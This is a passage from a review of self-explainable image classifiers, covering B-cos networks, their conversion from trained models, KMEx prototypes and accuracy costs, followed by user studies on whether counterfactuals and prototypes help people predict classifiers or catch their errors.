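Much of the accuracy loss in convolutional B-cos networks seems to come from removing the biases. When Böhle and colleagues trained ordinary networks without biases, the B-cos versions were about as accurate or better, and the B-cos ResNet-50 was ahead by 2.4 points. But a developer who doesn't need the explanation can keep the biases, so choosing a B-cos network still means losing some accuracy.

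### Converting a trained network

Training a foundation model from scratch can cost millions of dollars, and few developers would repeat it to get better explanations. In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) instead convert a trained network. They first rewrite it without changing its output. B-cos networks take six colour channels, the usual three and their inverses, so the conversion splits each first-layer weight between a colour and its inverse. The rest of the network already fits the B-cos form with B = 1 and biases. Arya and colleagues then set B to 2, remove the biases and fine-tune the network to recover its accuracy.

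The converted networks were on average 2.5 points more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch, and reached the same accuracy 5.2 times as fast. Five of the twelve were also more accurate than the black boxes they were converted from. However, fine-tuning gave them up to 90 extra passes through the training data, which the black boxes did not get.

Whether conversion appears to reduce accuracy depends on which version of ResNet-50 is the baseline. The two versions have the same architecture, but the newer weights come from longer training with more varied images. Conversion raised the older version's accuracy from 76.1% to 76.5% but lowered the newer one's from 80.9% to 77.3%, a loss of 3.6 points. The newer version is the fairer baseline, because a developer choosing between a black box and a converted network would use the best available weights. Repeating the longer training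 procedure during conversion might close some of the gap.

KMEx, by Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2023), in *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training*, changes much less. It keeps the trained encoder f and replaces only the last layer. For each class, it encodes the training images and divides their feature vectors into groups with k-means, a standard clustering method. The centre of each group becomes a prototype. The new classifier assigns an image x to the class of the prototype p with the smallest distance

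‖f(x) − p‖

and shows the training image closest to that prototype as the explanation. Gautam and colleagues used 20 prototypes per class for gender on CelebA and five per class elsewhere. On seven datasets, accuracy never fell by more than 0.3 points from the original ResNet-34, and on two it rose by 0.1.

KMEx also avoids unused prototypes. On MNIST, every KMEx prototype was the closest prototype to at least one training image, whereas 61% of ProtoPNet's prototypes were not the closest to any.

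### A blurred line between the two approaches

KMEx is self-explainable because its prototypes determine the class. But like a post-hoc method, it starts with a network trained without explanations in mind, and it leaves nearly all of that network unchanged. Gautam and colleagues argue that it is not a post-hoc method "per se", since it produces a different model that computes its predictions in a new way.

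The difference matters to someone who wants to understand the original network. Two classifiers with accuracies of 85.6% and 85.3% could disagree on 29% of the images if they never misclassified the same one. The shared encoder makes that much disagreement unlikely, but when the two models do disagree, KMEx's prototypes explain a decision that the original network did not make. A developer who replaces the original with the converted model avoids this problem.

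Another reason the reported accuracy losses vary so widely is that some methods restrict more of the calculation than others. KMEx, ProtoFM and DINO-QPM work on the features of a finished black box, which may already separate the classes well. Their small losses show that the last step can be made transparent with almost no loss of accuracy, but they give little evidence of how much accuracy would be lost by making the encoder understandable. B-cos networks restrict every layer, yet their features need not correspond to anything that people can name. Strict concept models, which must base their decisions on named attributes alone, lose the most accuracy.

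### Labels, computing time and choice of architecture

A built-in explanation can require extra labelling as well as reduce accuracy. For CUB, annotators judged 312 attributes on each of 11,788 photographs, or about 3.7 million judgements. At the same rate, ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training photographs would require about 400 million. Many recent concept models therefore use foundation models to define the concepts, which saves labour, but someone has to check that the concepts are correct. Prototype and B-cos networks don't need concept labels.

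Training time varies widely. KMEx needs only clustering. With its backbone frozen, DINO-QPM took 6 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 3 for a linear layer and 40 for a ResNet-50. The GdVAE is much slower to train, but post-hoc methods such as FiRe also need a trained generative model.

Prediction can also become slower. A diffusion classifier can take several seconds per image, whereas KMEx adds almost no time because it compares a CIFAR-10 image with only 50 prototypes.

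A built-in explanation may also not work well with the best available network. DINO-QPM's accuracy on CUB fell from 88.3% to 86.5% when Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the medium-sized DINOv2 with a larger one. They suspect that the larger network's patch features contain too little information about the image as a whole. With the original DINO, accuracy was only 37.1%. With a CLIP backbone, ProtoFM scored 93.6% on cars but only 77.4% on birds.

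Built-in explanations may also limit models that generate images. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) reports that building B-cos layers into a text-to-image model currently reduces generative performance.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

A decisive comparison would start from several sizes of the same foundation model and train an ordinary and a self-explainable classifier on each. Both would have the same number of trainable parameters, the same limits on retraining the backbone and the same amount of tuning. The tests should include ImageNet and large medical collections, with some images from hospitals that supplied no training data. If the accuracy gap stayed near zero as the backbones grew, Rudin's claim would hold for images at scale.

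The experiment would also have to tighten the restriction in steps and measure leakage at each one, as Saralajew and colleagues did for birds. Otherwise, a concept model could match the black box's accuracy without relying on its concepts. Testing concept lists of different lengths would show whether accuracy is lost by using concepts or by leaving important ones off the list.

Testing Rudin's argument about the electrical grid requires another kind of experiment, because the argument concerns what happens after people see the explanation. Two teams could start with the same flawed dataset and budget, one using a self-explainable model and the other a black box with post-hoc explanations. Each would look for errors, correct the data and retrain. The black-box team might do well, since DiDAE's counterfactuals have already helped correct a classifier that relied on railway tracks. Rudin has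 also proposed that organisations introducing black boxes for high-stakes decisions be required to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, which would produce such comparisons.

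## Do counterfactuals and prototypes help people

An explanation can be useless to the person reading it even if it is faithful to the classifier and does not reduce its accuracy. Researchers can test whether counterfactuals and prototypes help by asking people to predict the classifier's answers on new images, notice when an answer is wrong, or find a cue that the classifier should not be using.

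### Ratings of explanations

Many studies only ask people what they think of an explanation. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), 167 participants rated counterfactuals for tabular data on criteria such as whether they were satisfying. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) had 54 people judge whether the image patches behind a prototype showed one concept or several. In the thesis *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a radiologist rated the prototypes that ProtoPNet had learned from medical images and found about 88% of the malignant ones acceptable, but only 50% of the benign ones. Such ratings can identify prototypes that make no sense to an expert, but they don't measure what people can do with the good ones.

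Twelve radiology residents rated counterfactual chest X-rays in a study of Progressive Exaggeration by its developers. Each resident looked at six X-rays, at first with only a classifier's prediction of whether the heart was enlarged. Then, in random order, they saw a heatmap, a counterfactual from a GAN called CycleGAN, and a Progressive Exaggeration video in which the X-ray gradually changed until the classifier's prediction flipped.

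The residents rated how much they agreed that they understood the judgement on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.14 without an explanation, 3.31 with the heatmap, 3.24 with CycleGAN and 3.72 with the video. Only the difference between the video and no explanation was statistically significant. Even this result is uncertain, because the residents always saw the judgement alone first, and the analysis treated 72 answers per condition as independent although they came from only 12 people. The residents chose the video as the most helpful explanation in 57% of cases and the heatmap in 18%.

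The residents' comments show why a feeling of understanding is a poor measure. In 23 responses about the judgement alone, they said they understood it because they agreed with it or because they assumed, without evidence, that the classifier measured the heart as they would. The study did not test whether the video helped them predict the classifier's judgements or catch its mistakes.

### Predicting the model

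*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether prototypes help people predict the actions of a program that drives a simulated car, rather than the output of an image classifier. Two groups of 25 people made predictions in familiar and unfamiliar situations. The paper reports that prototypes helped people anticipate failures without making them more confident overall. If so, a questionnaire about confidence would not have detected the benefit.

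*Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis on large vision models, describes a stricter test with heatmaps. Participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. While studying, some saw real heatmaps, some saw none, and a control group saw maps of whatever stood out in the image, which contained no information about the classifier. The control group predicted the classifier's answers less accurately than the group that saw no heatmaps. A counterfactual that includes changes introduced by its generator might mislead people in the same way, but this experiment did not test counterfactuals.

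An easier task is to match an explanation to an image. *ProDG* (2026) tested this with a post-hoc method that generates pictures of prototypes for a classifier. Participants saw an image and chose the better match from two explanations, one built from the classes that the classifier had activated most strongly and one from random classes. They did significantly better than chance on ImageNet. But someone who sees a zebra in the image can choose the explanation with stripes without learning anything about how the classifier works.

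### Noticing wrong answers

The largest of these studies, *HIVE* by Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), recruited 950 participants online, 50 for each combination of method and task. It tested two kinds of heatmap, Grad-CAM and BagNet, and two prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. Most of the images were photographs of birds, and the participants never saw the names of the predicted species, so they had to rely on the explanations.

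In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible species and chose the correct one, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The table gives the results for birds, in percent.

| Method | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct species chosen, classifier right | Correct species chosen, classifier wrong |
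|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 26.4 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 | 32.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 | – |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 | – |

People accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. If right and wrong predictions were equally common, they would have judged about 60% of cases correctly with ProtoPNet and 53% with Grad-CAM, compared with 50% for guessing. In the task with four species, people did clearly better with Grad-CAM than with ProtoPNet, so the ranking of prototypes and heatmaps depends on the task.

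Kim and colleagues also asked people which species the classifier had predicted. When the classifier was wrong, people with Grad-CAM identified its prediction 53.6% of the time but the correct species only 26.4%. They could often tell what the classifier had predicted without recognizing that it was wrong.

Kim and colleagues interpret the acceptance of wrong predictions as confirmation bias, but their study cannot show how much the explanations contributed, because no group judged the predictions without them. Without species names, such a group would have had no basis for judging. Some participants may simply have tended to answer "correct". A more recent study of skin images suggests that explanations can mislead. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the study's finding that adding an explanation to an AI recommendation may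 do more harm than good in some situations, among both primary care physicians and lay people.

HIVE may also underestimate how much prototypes help people. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that participants had to give fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which people do unreliably, and that the study hid the similarity scores that the networks use. Hiding the scores does leave out an important part of how ProtoPNet works, since the network adds them up. But participants who could see the scores might have picked the species with the highest total without looking at the birds, and the test would then have measured their ability to add and compare numbers.

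A likely cause of ProtoTree's poor result is that people and the network disagree about what looks similar. The correlation between participants' similarity ratings and ProtoTree's scores was only 0.06, and Kim and colleagues found no significant relationship for ProtoPNet either. Hoffmann and colleagues demonstrated this mismatch with noise and compressed photographs, but it also appears when people rate ordinary matches. Confusion about decision trees is probably not the cause, because participants answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple practice tree correctly.

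Participants nevertheless valued explanations. In low-risk uses, such as identifying birds for study, they would have given up explanations only for a gain of 6.2 percentage points in accuracy, and in high-risk uses, such as self-driving cars, only for a gain of 10.9 points. Most of the accuracy gaps between self-explainable classifiers and black boxes are smaller than that. But this preference is weak evidence that explanations are useful, since the same participants often failed to detect errors with them.

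### Finding a hidden bias

*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) recruited people online to use an editing tool on a ProtoPNet with 1,509 prototypes, some of which matched misleading patches planted in the images. Participants were told to remove prototypes that clearly focused on those patches. This tests whether people can correct a problem they have been told about, which is easier than discovering one themselves.

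In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could discover which features a classifier uses. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. Leg position distinguished the animals, but in ambiguous cases a Stretchy was more likely to be red and a Peeky more likely to be blue. Rounder blocks were also more common in clear examples of Stretchy. A classifier trained on these pictures relied mainly on the legs, but also on colour and, to a lesser extent, shape. Participants had never seen the animals before, so they could not rely on prior knowledge.

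Each participant saw one kind of explanation and decided whether the classifier used each of five attributes. One group saw counterfactuals generated by the classifier itself, an invertible network, by moving an image's code along the classifier's weights, as in the GdVAE's Euclidean version. Another group saw concepts that a post-hoc method discovered automatically and displayed as highlighted regions. The baseline group saw 50 ordinary pictures, sorted by how strongly the classifier favoured each animal. Of 240 participants, 192 remained after Sixt and colleagues excluded those whose written answers were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

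| Attribute | Used by the classifier | Ordinary pictures | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Colour | Yes | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | Yes | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Posture | No | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| Background | No | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Average | – | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

Counterfactuals helped people find the colour bias, which was hard to see in the ordinary pictures. But they also led more people to believe that the background mattered, so their overall advantage of 3.7 points was not statistically significant. The counterfactuals changed the background slightly. Twenty-one participants mentioned this, and 12 of them concluded that the background was relevant.

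The classifier's exact inverse produced the images, so a poor generator cannot explain this mistake. The answer key is also debatable. Changing only the background altered the classifier's decision for 2.6% of images, not far below the 3.9% for block shape. Sixt and colleagues counted the background as irrelevant because its effect had no consistent direction. Some participants who answered "relevant" may have been right in the sense that the background can change individual decisions.

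The concepts misled people, who did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Many expected the method to highlight a single relevant feature, but the highlighted regions usually covered the whole animal, including its colour, shape and posture. This result does not apply to concept bottleneck models, which name their concepts, and the study did not test prototypes.

The baseline is the most useful part of the design. A developer can always sort images by the classifier's score, without a generator or special architecture, so an explanation method is worth the effort only if it helps people more than the sorted images do. The sorted images worked well here partly because the animals vary in only a few ways. Photographs of faces vary in hundreds of details, so a sorted grid of them might be much harder to read.

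### Experts who audit medical classifiers

Unlike most online participants, doctors can tell whether a visible change is medically meaningful. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used this expertise in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* to examine five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless skin lesions, including two smartphone apps. The journal version is titled *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

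Researchers trained an improved version of Progressive Exaggeration for each classifier and made two counterfactuals per photograph, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. Comparing these with each other, instead of with the original, cancels out any change that the generator makes to every image. Two dermatologists independently described the differences in thousands of pairs without knowing which image the classifier had labeled malignant.

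Darker pigment in the lesion was the most frequent difference for all five classifiers, and it usually made a melanoma prediction more likely, as it would for a dermatologist. Some classifiers also responded to irregular pigment networks or a blue-white veil, both recognised signs of melanoma. But the dermatologists also noted differences outside the lesion, such as hair, skin texture, brown spots and a pink tint across the whole image. DeGrave and colleagues think that the medical relevance of several of these is debatable and that the dependence on lighting and colour is almost certainly undesirable.

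They then checked one finding without a generator by shifting the colour of 20,260 photographs. The classifier DeepDerm was more likely to classify pinker images as benign, and the app Scanoma was more likely to classify them as malignant, as the counterfactuals had suggested. This is much stronger evidence than the dermatologists' descriptions alone. Most of the other attributes could not be tested this way, because nobody can reliably add, say, an irregular pigment network to a photograph without changing anything else.

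Scanoma's judgements of the counterfactual pairs agreed most closely with those of the dermatologists, although other classifiers were more accurate. A classifier whose explanations look right to doctors is therefore not necessarily the most accurate one. The audit was also limited to differences that the dermatologists could see and describe. Malignant counterfactuals often had darker background skin, but it was unclear from the pictures whether the classifiers responded to skin tone or to lighting.

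*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) applied StylEx, which changes one attribute at a time, to eight tasks with photographs of the eye, scans of the retina and chest X-rays. A panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists then discussed what each attribute was and why it might help the classifier. The table shows some of their interpretations.

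| Change in the image | Prediction that became more likely | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Spokes in the lens of the eye | Cataract | Known sign |
| Wider veins in the retina | Smoker | Known association |
| Larger left side of the heart | Abnormal chest X-ray | Known sign |
| Thicker eyeliner | Low haemoglobin | Confounder, since low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age |
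| Darker X-ray | Abnormal chest X-ray | Probable confounder, since sicker patients more often have X-rays from portable machines |
| Paler eyelid margin | High long-term blood sugar | Possible new cue, perhaps related to glands in the eyelid |

The known signs are a check that the method can find something real. A heatmap could easily hide a confounder like eyeliner, because colour around the eyelashes might suggest that the classifier had found a medical sign there. The eyelid finding is only a hypothesis. StylEx shows that the classifier responds to paler eyelid margins, not that diabetes causes them, and Lang and colleagues warn against using the cue alone for screening.

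The panel included social scientists to prevent mistakes that clinicians might make. A classifier that predicted patients' race from X-rays responded to bones being more visible, which could suggest a biological difference in bone density. The panel pointed out that environment and past living conditions also affect bones, and that the dataset recorded neither.

In both audits, experts found cues that nobody had told them to look for, and most controlled studies do not test whether people can do this. But neither audit compared its counterfactuals with prototypes, heatmaps or a sorted grid of ordinary images. Dermatologists who looked through such a grid might also have noticed the pink tint. Nobody knows the full list of cues, so we cannot tell how many the experts missed. Lang and colleagues report that the panel could clearly see some of the changes but could not explain them. The GdVAE's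 female-looking prototypes are evidence of the same kind as the audits, but weaker, because the model's own developers noticed them.

### Why proximity and realism scores are not enough

Studies of people are slow, so developers usually report how realistic their counterfactuals are and how close they are to the original images. These measures can be misleading. The radiology residents rated CycleGAN's X-rays as more realistic than those of the developers' method (4.55 against 4.24) and more like the same patient (4.51 against 4.14), and CycleGAN also had the better FID. But it changed the classifier's answer only about half the time, and in 23 responses the residents could see no change. They chose it as the most helpful explanation in only 16% of cases.

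A small change can also have a large effect on what people believe. In the experiment with Peeky and Stretchy, the counterfactuals changed the background about a tenth as much as they changed the animal's colour. This would barely affect a proximity score, but it misled some participants. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) makes a related criticism for loan applications, where proximity may not reflect how much effort a change would take the applicant. In photographs, changes with the same proximity score can differ greatly in how noticeable they are.

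Realistic counterfactual images can make errors harder to catch. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, eye specialists could hardly distinguish counterfactual images of the retina from real ones. A specialist who cannot recognise a generated image may also fail to notice a detail that the generator added by mistake.

Scores for heatmaps have the same weakness. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between three measures of how well Grad-CAM's heatmaps located the object and people's confidence in the predictions.

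### The missing study

None of these experiments gives the same people both counterfactuals and prototypes for the same classification task and measures what they can do with each. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) comes closest. Its 24 participants saw heatmap, concept and prototype explanations, and in interactive versions they could edit an attribute of the image and watch the prediction and the explanation change. The explanations were mock-ups, which let the researchers control what everyone saw. Mock-ups suit an exploratory study of what people want, but they cannot show whether real explanations help people understand a real classifier.

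A model such as the GdVAE would allow a direct comparison of prototypes and counterfactuals, because it provides both for the same decisions. With two separate classifiers, one might be easier to predict than the other. A second experiment could compare an ordinary classifier and its post-hoc counterfactuals with a prototype network, which is the choice developers face. Each experiment would need a sorted grid of ordinary images as a baseline.

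Existing studies provide most of the tasks. *GANterfactual* tested counterfactual X-rays on people without medical training, and Sixt and colleagues describe its task as predicting the classifier's answers. A task for noticing errors comes from *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays*, in which Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2023) had two radiologists rate their confidence in 240 predictions, half of which were false positives. For finding biases, researchers could plant a different cue in each round, so that what people learned from one explanation would not reveal the answer in the next. They should vary the order of the explanations between participants for the same reason.

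The study would have to be larger than most earlier ones. If people's scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, reliably detecting a difference of 3.7 points would take about 460 people per group, compared with the 62 and 71 that Sixt and colleagues analysed. Having each person use both explanations would reduce that number. The cost is manageable, since Sixt and colleagues spent about £5,000 on all their studies, including the pilots. Finding enough specialists is harder but possible. The Radiological Society of North America describes a study in which 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI assistant.
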